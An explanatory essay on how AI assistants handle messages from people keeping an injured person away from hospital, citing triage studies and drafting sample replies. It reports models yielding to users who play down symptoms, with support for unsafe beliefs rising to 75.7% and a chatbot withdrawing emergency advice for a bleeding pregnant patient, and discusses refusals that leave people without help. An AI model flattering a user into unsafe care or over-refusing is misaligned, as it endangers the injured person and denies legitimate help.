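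Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of adding remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the 30 borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 13.3% of replies with these remarks, compared with 3.3% without them.

Shifts became four times as common, not nearly twelve times, although the published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). A simple odds ratio from the two percentages would be about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the cases.

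The shifts also went in both directions, with 21 of the 40 towards less urgent care. This may be partly because some of the added remarks were false alarms. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable, and in cases with one correct answer the remarks had no significant effect. One reassuring comment is therefore unlikely to stop ChatGPT Health from recommending emergency care in a clear emergency, but it may change the advice when more than one answer is acceptable. ChatGPT Health already tended to advise waiting in such cases. When the doctors accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 48 hours, it chose the appointment 72.7% of the time.

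In the second half, mentioning a barrier made no significant difference to the urgency of the advice. This is mildly good news for the sender of the ladder message, since the roommate's lack of money shouldn't make an assistant treat his injury as less serious. But the confidence intervals were wide enough to allow for a real effect. The researchers also scored only urgency, so a reply could count as correct while offering no help with the bill.

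### Do other models make the same mistakes?

Mount Sinai acknowledged that the test covered one product at one moment. The format may also have caused some of the failures, because ChatGPT Health had to pick a letter and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models, without the variations in race, sex, barriers and other people's opinions. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to pick a letter for the reworded cases, the rate was 21%.

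The scorers read every prose reply counted as a miss as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed a small sample of replies considered 20 of 23 safe. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often assistants miss emergencies.

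Still, 60% of the prose replies made more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. This is sensible advice for a patient who is willing to go to hospital, but a family that has already decided it can't go may take each condition as permission to stay home. A partner who wants to keep a woman at home can avoid checking.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 replies to high-risk questions, and the share that advised less urgent care than needed was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

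In *CARE-BENCH* (August 2026), Hua, Na and Ayubcha describe a test that comes closer to a real conversation. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources and revealed each in up to three stages, so the right response could change from asking a question to urging the patient to get help now. They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. The table shows results for six of the models without special instructions.

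| Model | Urgent cases missed | Non-urgent cases treated as urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% |

Among these six, the models that missed fewer urgent cases raised more false alarms. There were only 51 urgent stages, so a miss rate of 5.9% is three misses. The researchers limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off advice that came late in a long answer.

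When the patient had not yet given enough information, the models should have asked for more, but they did so only 19.0% of the time. An instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment. The failure to ask is the most relevant result for the ladder message, which doesn't mention how far the roommate fell, whether he passed out or whether he takes blood thinners. Without asking, an assistant can't tell whether he has only a bump or might have a bleed.

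Models may also make poor use of the answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a test of models at five points in a patient's conversation with a triage nurse. Evidence that came after the patient's first complaint did not improve the models' performance.

### When the user argues back

A worried family rarely sends just one message. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 dialogues in which a user defends an unsafe belief over five messages, citing past experience, then friends, then something read or watched, and finally demanding agreement. The share of replies supporting the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the appeal to past experience and 75.7% by the fifth message. Models did worst in dialogues about whether symptoms needed medical care. Even the most resistant model, GPT-5.4-Mini,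 gave at least one unsafe reply in half of its conversations.

Most of the 20 models tested were open models, many of them small, and the scripted users were probably pushier than most real ones. But "he banged his head last year and was fine" is an ordinary thing for a user to write, and that kind of argument worsened the models' answers the most in this test.

Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, found a similar weakness in three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya, using simulated patients who played down their symptoms. When one patient was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding, the Kenyan chatbot first gave the correct emergency advice. After she suggested that the bleeding came from sex and said it had stopped, the chatbot told her it was usually not a problem. Initially, the chatbot stood by its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios.

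After the developers changed its instructions and the software around it, the chatbot held firm in every such scenario. One of the faults, unrelated to medical judgement, was that the software could close a conversation when a patient said "thanks", even with an emergency unresolved. The lead authors work for the company behind the testing method, and the developers had studied the earlier failures before the final round, so the chatbot may do less well with real patients. But the improvement suggests developers can fix much of this problem if they look for it.

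The pregnant patient's later messages contained no new medical reason to worry less. An assistant has grounds to lower its estimate of the danger if the family in the pills message finds the bottle and it contains vitamin C, but not if they only repeat that the brother looks well and that they can't go.

### When the reason belongs to someone else

In the cases so far, the injured person might share the sender's reason for staying at home. But in the push message, the partner may not have refused to go to the hospital, or may have refused only because the sender was standing over her.

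Some abusers keep their partners from medical care. In the survey by McCloskey and colleagues, about 17% of women who had suffered abuse in the past year reported that a partner had interfered with their health care, compared with about 2% of other women. The researchers recruited the women at clinics, so they missed anyone whose partner had kept her away completely. Most of the abused women did not report interference, so an abusive partner may be telling the truth when he says she doesn't want to go.

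A small child can't have chosen to avoid the hospital, which makes a child's case simpler in one respect. Parents normally decide about treatment, but the bill or child-welfare visit they fear mainly threatens them and isn't a medical reason for the child to wait. Doctors can generally treat a child in an emergency without a parent's consent, and courts can overrule a parent who refuses.

Loving parents can still make a fatal mistake. In one of Mittal and colleagues' South African scenarios, a child with an ear infection had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, possible signs of meningitis. The mother wanted to wait until morning because it was late, and the chatbot agreed. After repairs, it refused seven times to tell her waiting was safe, but it never recommended anything more urgent than "clinic or pharmacy soon".

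Adults who depend on a carer can be in a similar position. Suppose a woman with dementia falls, and the son who looks after her fears that hospital staff will accuse him of neglect. His fear may be reasonable, and he may have done nothing wrong. But her age makes a slow bleed inside her skull more likely, and he could mistake new confusion for her usual confusion. If he has legal authority to make her medical decisions, he has to use it for her benefit, not to protect himself.

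### Who is able to refuse?

An adult with decision-making capacity can generally refuse treatment, even if the refusal is unwise. He has capacity if he can understand what might be wrong and what could happen, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice. The law in England and Wales uses roughly this test, and American doctors use a similar one. Capacity applies to one decision at one time, so a drunk man who lacks it at midnight may have it again by morning.

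One way to check whether a person has the capacity to refuse care is to ask him to explain the choice in his own words. Suppose the roommate says, "I know I could have a bleed and die of it, but I'd rather take that chance than owe thousands of dollars." He probably has capacity, even if his friend disagrees with him. If he answers every question with "I'm fine, stop fussing", nobody can tell whether he understands the risk. Doctors normally presume that an adult has capacity, but a recent blow to the head is a good reason to check.

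A patient can also lose capacity after refusing care. The man revived with naloxone may clearly refuse an ambulance and be unable to decide anything an hour later. When a patient can't decide, doctors give emergency treatment unless they know of a valid refusal. That rule is harder to apply to the person in rural Ohio who would rather have died than have a spouse call 911, because the wish was sincere and came before any overdose. But the person wanted to keep the spouse out of trouble, which is different from not wanting treatment. In England, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment must be written, signed and witnessed.

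A valid refusal must also be voluntary. The partner in the push message may understand the risk and still agree not to go to the hospital because she is afraid of what will happen if she goes. An assistant can't tell from a secondhand report whether she understands the risk or is choosing freely. The case in the drink message is easier to judge because the man is unconscious and hasn't refused care.

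### A guilty sender can borrow any innocent reason

A perpetrator can give any of the innocent reasons for staying at home, so giving one doesn't clear the sender. It also isn't evidence of guilt just because a liar could say the same thing. If guilty and innocent people mention money equally often, the estimated chance of guilt in the ladder message stays at 6% when the sender mentions it.

An innocent reason for avoiding the hospital doesn't make the injury less dangerous. If an assistant gave less urgent advice to anyone with a sympathetic story, the people most at risk would include victims whose attackers could tell such a story.

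The possibility of a lie matters more for what the sender says about symptoms than for the reason given for avoiding hospital. Someone who would invent a bill to keep his partner at home would also write that she is "just tired". But honest senders can be just as wrong, as Ayrin Santoso's family were about her mother's eyesight.

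## How can an assistant help without deciding who is guilty?

The roommate in the ladder message may have slipped, or the sender may have shoved him. If he is bleeding inside his skull, the warning signs and the treatment are the same either way, so an assistant can write most of its reply without knowing which happened. The reply should depend mainly on how much danger he is in.

### Danger signs and first aid

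An assistant should begin by saying when to call an ambulance, because a frightened sender may read only the first few lines. After a blow to the head, the sender should call one if the injured person:

- is hard to wake, confused or increasingly drowsy
- has a seizure or vomits more than once
- has a headache that keeps getting worse
- has weakness, numbness, slurred speech or trouble seeing
- has one pupil larger than the other, or clear fluid coming from the nose or ears

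Even without these signs, people should go to hospital straight away if they blacked out, take blood thinners, are over 65, had been drinking, or fell more than about three feet, as most people who fall off ladders do.

Someone who has overdosed needs an ambulance if they are hard to wake, have a seizure, struggle to breathe or have blue or grey lips. Someone who has taken too many tablets needs expert advice at once, even if they seem well.

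The assistant can then give first aid advice for the minutes before help arrives. If the person isn't breathing normally, the sender should start chest compressions, and the emergency dispatcher can explain how. If the person is unconscious but breathing, he should lie on his side. Anyone who might have taken an opioid should get naloxone, which is very unlikely to harm someone who hasn't. Pressing a clean cloth on a scalp wound slows the bleeding, and a person with neck pain or numb limbs should keep still. Nobody should make a poisoned person vomit.

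### Asking what makes the hospital difficult

An assistant can ask "What's making the hospital difficult?" rather than "Why won't you take him?", which sounds like an accusation. The first question assumes there is a reason, and the sender can answer by mentioning a bill, a warrant or a bad memory.

It is useful to hear the reason from the person who refused, because other people often give their own view of it. *Are they really refusing to travel?* examined British ambulance records of patients who had "refused to travel". Of 320 records that clearly gave a reason, 220 gave the crew's view and 100 gave the patient's. In 52 of those 100, the patient had a plan for getting care or checking on the problem later. One woman was recorded as refusing even though she was going to hospital in her husband's car, which she preferred.

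A person may also have an ordinary reason for avoiding the hospital. For *The Impact of Online Medical Control Physician Involvement on Outcomes*, Potter (2024) reviewed recorded calls about 164 patients around Portland, Oregon, who had at first refused an ambulance. Half didn't want a medical evaluation, 15% thought a hospital wouldn't help and 8% were worried about cost. People who fear the bill most may never call an ambulance, so worry about cost is probably more common among people who write to an assistant.

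Once the sender names a barrier, the assistant should tell the truth about it, even when it is bad news. In the roommate's case, it should admit that the bill could be large. The caller in rural Ohio went to jail on old warrants, so a promise that nothing would happen would have been false. A sender who catches the assistant in a comforting falsehood also has less reason to believe what it says about the danger signs.

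Carrillo, Ignell and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Steps for Determining Capacity to Refuse Emergency Medical Services Transport*, asked 19 specialists what a doctor should cover with a patient who turns down an ambulance. The panel agreed on 16 steps but not on how to handle worries about cost. One difficulty was that asking about money could look like checking whether the patient can pay, which might break the law guaranteeing emergency care. That law binds hospitals, so an assistant can talk about the bill more freely.

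The panel also changed "the consequences of transport refusal" to the risks of refusing and the benefits of going. Warnings cover only the risks, and the roommate might care more that a clear scan would let him sleep tonight without someone checking on him.

### Second-best routes, and hearing from the injured person

If the injured person still won't go, the assistant should offer the best remaining option. If someone has overdosed but is awake, that option is a poison centre. A nurse line or urgent-care clinic can assess a minor bump to the head, though most clinics can't do head scans. Domestic-violence hotline staff can talk through the risks of a police report before anyone decides whether to file one.

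Paramedics make similar compromises. In *‘You’re not just a medical professional’*, Williams-Yuen, Minaker and colleagues (2020) interviewed ten paramedics in Vancouver about patients they had revived from overdoses. The paramedics described listening to patients' stories and mentioning the blankets, food and social workers at the hospital. One said that trying to persuade patients sometimes felt like begging. If patients still refused to go, some paramedics offered them a lift to an overdose prevention site, where staff could watch them.

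A refusal isn't always final. Ebben, Vloet and colleagues (2017), in *A patient-safety and professional perspective on non-conveyance in ambulance care*, reviewed 67 studies of patients whom ambulance crews did not take to hospital. Depending on the study, 4.6% to 19.0% of them went to an emergency department within a day or two, and 0.2% to 3.5% died within 24 hours. The studies covered very different patients, including some whom the crews had decided to leave at home, but the figures are a good reason to tell someone who has just refused to go which danger signs to watch for.

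The assistant should also invite the injured person to join in if they are awake. The roommate can say whether he blacked out, and he may be less worried about money than his friend is. The assistant needs to be careful when the sender may be violent, because the sender can read every question and answer. Asking "Has he hurt you before?" on a shared screen could put a woman in danger, but the assistant can safely ask "Does your neck hurt?" or say that hospital staff often speak to patients alone.

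Most of this helps victims of accidents and assaults equally. Two further steps matter more after an assault but don't burden an innocent sender. The injured person should keep their own phone within reach, and a second person, such as a neighbour or relative, should check on them. These steps help after an accident if the first carer falls asleep, and after an assault they give the victim a way to call for help and a witness.

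### How much home care to describe

The more dangerous the situation, the less an assistant should say about looking after someone at home.

| Situation | Where to go | Home care to describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small bump; awake, with no danger signs or added risks | Home is reasonable; a nurse line if unsure | Rest, paracetamol, somebody to stay for 24 hours, and when to get help |
| Blackout, long fall or blood thinners; or an overdose in someone who seems well | Hospital now for the injury; poison centre now for the overdose | First aid on the way; danger signs to watch for if the person still refuses |
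| Any danger sign | Ambulance now | First aid until it arrives |

Home care is the right treatment for a small bump, but the sender cannot treat a bleed in the brain at home. In that case, a detailed plan for the night would take time to read and would suggest that staying home could work.

The table doesn't include the sender's guilt, because withholding the advice from people who seem guilty would also deny it to innocent people who write clumsily.

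### Judging the reply as well as the sender

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a related idea in the safety training behind GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. The researchers gave one of those models, o3, two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the blunter one, though a bomber could have sent either.

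Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited one, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises, and each reply earns a reward:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. In a hypothetical example, a flat refusal of the ladder message might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply with danger signs and advice about the bill might score 0.9 and 1, for a reward of 0.9. A reply that helped a sender invent a story for the doctor might also score 0.9 for helpfulness, but a safety score of 0 would make its reward 0. If training added the scores instead, the reply with the invented story would get 0.9, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1.

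In a controlled test that changed only the safety training, human reviewers compared two models' replies to ChatGPT requests about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, and the safe-completion model was only slightly safer, but it was much more helpful.

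The method doesn't fit medical emergencies perfectly. The safety score measures whether a reply breaks OpenAI's content rules, so "let him sleep it off" might score well despite being dangerous advice. The helpfulness score covers the user's goals and wellbeing, but in all four messages someone else is in danger. Under the rules, the model also had to refuse, courteously, whenever a user stated a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information was otherwise allowed. The sender of the drink message describes something already done and asks for help. An assistant that mistook the confession for a plan might refuse, leaving the unconscious man without that help.

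Later tests have shown that partial help is hard to give safely. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of requests that keep the task the same but change the apparent intent. For the ambiguous requests, an AI judge rated 58% of vague, high-level answers unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and addressed that task concretely. The requests concerned subjects such as hacking and poisons, so the percentages don't carry over to first aid. But an assistant can take the same approach to the ladder message, answering "How do I take care of him here?" by explaining how to tell whether he can stay at home and how to get him examined for less money.

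Small changes in wording still matter. In about a quarter of the sets, some paraphrases of the same ambiguous request got safe answers and others got unsafe ones. Photographs may add another difficulty, since a sender who can't describe a wound may well photograph it. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images, found that even the GPT-5 family gave safe completions only 7.9% of the time on average, though those models are now old.

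People get better answers when they explain a harmless purpose. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose innocent requests looked harmful. GPT-5.4's first replies met 31% of what the user needed, while the conversation as a whole met 65% after the user had explained. Complaining about a refusal without adding information made replies less useful. This supports asking what is stopping someone from going to a hospital, since a frightened sender may not think to explain it.

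The explanations also raised the share of GPT-5.4's conversations containing a harmful answer from 4% to 22%, partly because longer conversations offer more chances for one. All the simulated users were honest, but a liar could type the same explanations. An assistant should therefore adapt what it says about the bill or the police to the sender's story, but it should not help with concealment, whatever the story.

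### Where guilt changes the reply

Some requests would harm the injured person or protect whoever hurt them. An assistant shouldn't help a sender hide evidence, invent a story for clinicians, keep someone from care they want, or evade a report that a doctor must make. For example, it should refuse to help make a bruise look older, to coach a woman to say she fell, or to suggest ways of keeping her in the house.

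An assistant can refuse to help with a false story or with throwing away drugs without accusing anyone, because both can also get in the way of treatment. A doctor who hears "she fell" may not look for the injuries that a blow or strangling can cause. A friend who wants to throw away drugs before the ambulance comes should leave the packet where it is, whether or not the friend is a poisoner, because the crew needs to know what the person took.

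An assistant can explain the law without helping someone evade it. If the partner in the push message asks whether a doctor would have to call the police, the assistant should answer truthfully, even if the answer makes her hesitate. It can give the sender the same answer, but it should not give either of them a false account of the injury to stop the doctor from reporting it.

An assistant can refuse a request and still help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's refusals in place while steering it to explain them and offer constructive alternatives. If someone asks how to hide a partner's bruise, the assistant should decline and then list the signs that the partner needs a doctor.

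### Replies to the four messages

These replies are written for senders in the United States. The ladder message could get this one:

> He needs a 911 call if he is hard to wake, confused, vomiting repeatedly or having a seizure, or if he has a worsening headache, weakness or slurred speech. Even without these, he should go to the ER now if he blacked out, takes blood thinners, had been drinking, or fell more than about three feet. The ER has to examine him whether or not he can pay. The bill could be large, but he can ask for charity care afterwards. A friend can drive him if he is fully awake and has no neck pain. If he refuses, somebody should stay with him for 24 hours and call 911 if any of those signs appear. Having none yet doesn't mean he's safe. How far did he fall, and did he black out? Can he answer for himself?

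The reply recommends going to hospital before saying what to do if he refuses, and it mentions the bill because the sender did. The questions come last, so the sender has the most important advice even without answering them.

The pills message needs a faster route to an expert:

> Call 911 if he is hard to wake, struggling to breathe or having a seizure. Otherwise call Poison Help now at 1-800-222-1222, even if he looks well. It's free and confidential. Have the packet ready, and tell them how many he took and when. Don't make him vomit. If they say he needs a hospital, go straight away, because some treatments work best early. I can't promise that immigration officers won't be there. The hospital must treat the emergency, and he can decline questions about his status. If one of you is at less risk, that person could go with him. If he might have taken the pills on purpose, don't leave him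 alone, and move any others out of reach.

This reply doesn't list symptoms to watch for overnight, because watching can't replace a blood test. It also separates the family's danger from the brother's by suggesting that a neighbour could take him while a parent who fears arrest stays at home.

In the push message, the sender has admitted causing the injury, and nobody has heard from the partner. After the same danger signs as in the ladder reply, the assistant could continue:

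> She should go to the ER now if she blacked out, takes blood thinners, or had any pressure on her neck, even if she feels fine. If she's thinking clearly, the decision is hers, so I'd like her to read this. What worries her about going? Hospital staff may want to see her alone and will ask what happened. In some states a doctor has to tell the police about an assault. She can talk that through privately with the National Domestic Violence Hotline at 1-800-799-7233, whose staff also talk to people who have hurt a partner. She should keep her phone with her, and someone else should check on her tonight. If she wants to go at any point, she should have your help getting there.

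The admission explains most of the differences from the ladder reply. The line about her neck could save her life if the push was only part of what happened. The reply mentions the hotline openly, as something either of them might use, because the sender would see any secret message to her. If the sender answers for her again, the assistant should repeat the invitation once and treat her wishes as unknown.

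The reply to the drink message is the shortest:

> Call 911 now and put the phone on speaker. If he isn't breathing normally, start chest compressions, and the dispatcher will guide you. If he is breathing, roll him onto his side and keep watching his breathing. Give naloxone if you have it. Tell the dispatcher exactly what was in the drink. The dispatcher will ask questions, and the police may too, but he could die without help.

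Because the man won't wake, the assistant doesn't ask about barriers to care or suggest a clinic instead. It should give almost the same reply to a panicking friend at a party. If the sender says they are leaving, the assistant should tell them to call first and unlock the door. That advice might help a criminal get away, but withholding it wouldn't keep the criminal there, and giving it could help the ambulance crew reach the man sooner.

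### Does advice about home care keep people at home?

Evidence from drug overdoses suggests that some people stay home because someone there can help them. Most people interviewed in Seattle for *I don’t let anybody die on my watch* expected witnesses to reverse many overdoses without an ambulance. One would call 911 only if they had no naloxone. In rural Ohio, several people told Colston and colleagues about 911 calls that somebody cancelled once the person who had overdosed regained consciousness.

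Carnevale, Canning and colleagues (2026) used Connecticut records to study 15,025 people who survived suspected overdoses, in *Impact of Bystander Naloxone on Emergency Medical Transport Refusal After Opioid Overdose*. Among those who got their first naloxone from a bystander, 16.1% refused to go to hospital, compared with 6.2% of those treated by first responders. The records cover only overdoses for which somebody called 911, so they leave out people who never called because the naloxone had worked.

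Still, five in six of the people whom bystanders had treated did go to hospital. Helpers can also treat someone on the spot and call an ambulance. *The implementation and role of a staff naloxone program* covers 1,758 occasions when staff at community sites in British Columbia gave naloxone. Somebody called 911 for 81.8% of the overdoses. These helpers were at work and probably had instructions to call, so frightened friends would call less often. Users of the Pittsburgh programme seldom called, and the contrast suggests that the setting and the instructions matter a great deal.

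Saloner and colleagues found no clear link between owning naloxone and whether anyone had called 911 at a survivor's last overdose. This is less reassuring than it seems because the researchers asked about ownership at the time of the interview. Hospitals had given kits to most of the survivors they treated, so some people owned naloxone because somebody had called 911.

The objection is therefore partly right, and it is stronger for head injuries than for opioids. Naloxone restores breathing, so it can be worth having even if it leads some people to skip the ambulance. Watching someone with a head injury doesn't treat the injury, and it helps only if someone notices a danger sign and the injured person goes to hospital. An assistant should describe watching as a way to decide when to go to hospital and never call it treatment.

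### Does asking about reasons delay care?

In *Online medical control and initial refusal of care*, doctors' calls about patients who refused an ambulance lasted more than five minutes on average. Someone who has stopped breathing can't wait that long, so the reply to the drink message asks no questions. In the other replies, the question comes after the urgent advice, so it delays only a sender who waits for another answer before acting. The assistant can prevent some of that delay by writing "call first, then tell me".

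Findings differ on whether talking to a doctor changes patients' minds. The study of call times found that patients who spoke to a doctor were more likely to agree to go to hospital. Potter found no difference, with about 31% of patients who had talked to a doctor set to go by ambulance, compared with 33% of those who hadn't.

A firm recommendation may work better than discussion alone. In 1998, Burstein, Hollander and colleagues, in *Refusal of out-of-hospital medical care*, reported on 130 patients near New York who had tried to refuse care and then spoken to a doctor. When the doctor was very assertive, 81% went to hospital, compared with 19% when the doctor was less so. But doctors were more assertive with patients they thought were sicker, and those patients may have been readier to go. (The patients who went had similar complaints and vital signs to those who didn't, which weakens that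 explanation without ruling it out.)

Potter's result is probably weaker evidence, even though it looks stronger. All 37 patients whom a doctor told to go were to be transported, compared with 11.8% of those whose refusal the doctor accepted. But a doctor who argued for hospital and then gave up would probably count as having accepted the refusal, so the method could hardly record a failure to persuade. Crews also restrained seven of the 52 people they were to transport. An assistant can't restrain anyone and shouldn't encourage a sender to try.

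The evidence modestly supports plain wording. "He needs to go to hospital now" is better than "you may wish to consider seeking care", especially from an assistant that can't show urgency through its tone of voice. Repeating the advice has limits. One of the Vancouver paramedics told Williams-Yuen and colleagues that little would change the mind of someone who had firmly decided not to go, though patients who felt that a paramedic cared about them were more willing to listen.

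All these studies observed ordinary calls, so none can separate the effect of the conversation from differences between patients who had it and those who didn't. Veeva's *Physician engagement in EMS transport refusal rates* describes a planned study of about 250 patients in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to measure how a doctor's involvement affects their decisions. Unlike the roommate, who has only a friend with a phone, those patients will have a paramedic beside them and a doctor on the line.
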